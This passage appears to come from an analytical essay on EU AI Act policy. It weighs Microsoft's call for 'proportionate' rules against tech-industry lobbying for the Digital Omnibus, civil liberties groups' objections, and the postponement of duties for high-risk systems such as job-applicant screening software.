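### "Proportionate" rules and the critics of lobbying

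In the foreword, Linde said Microsoft's central request was for "clear and proportionate rules that protect individuals while enabling Europe to continue innovating". Hardly anyone would ask for disproportionate rules, so the phrase means little until someone applies it to a particular law.

In *EU to simplify AI Act amid pressure from tech giants*, the columnist John Whelan attributed the Digital Omnibus's revision of the AI Act to "sustained lobbying" by large American companies and the European technology sector. In July 2025, 56 AI companies based in the EU had signed a letter urging the Commission to pause parts of the Act. That October, an industry association whose members include Apple, Meta and Amazon began a campaign for simpler rules.

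Civil liberties groups objected to the whole simplification effort. In *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), Liberties urged lawmakers to flatly reject calls to "stop the clock" on the Act and to uphold the labelling duties in Article 50. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights organisations, feared that the Commission would undo safeguards the EU had spent a decade building.

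Linde and Liberties agreed on labelling. Her metadata proposal is of little use unless AI companies attach labels, and Microsoft had asked for quick work on the code. The Commission's proposal nevertheless included transitional periods for some transparency duties on generative AI, as the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) explained.

The larger dispute was over high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The amendment postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and, for some, August 2028. *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), by another law firm, Lewis Silkin, defended the proposed delay and described the changes to the Act as "calibration, not capitulation", because standards were unfinished and national authorities still had to hire staff. This is a reasonable argument about enforcement, but job applicants rejected by such software during the 16-month delay do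 not have the Act's protection.

Either side of that dispute could use Linde's word "proportionate", and there is no evidence that she lobbied for the delay. Her own requests show her position more clearly. The penalties she supports would fall mostly on people who misuse AI, while the changes she wants in privacy law would give companies more freedom. Some of these measures would probably help victims, but they would also suit Microsoft, and none would require much of the companies that build the models.
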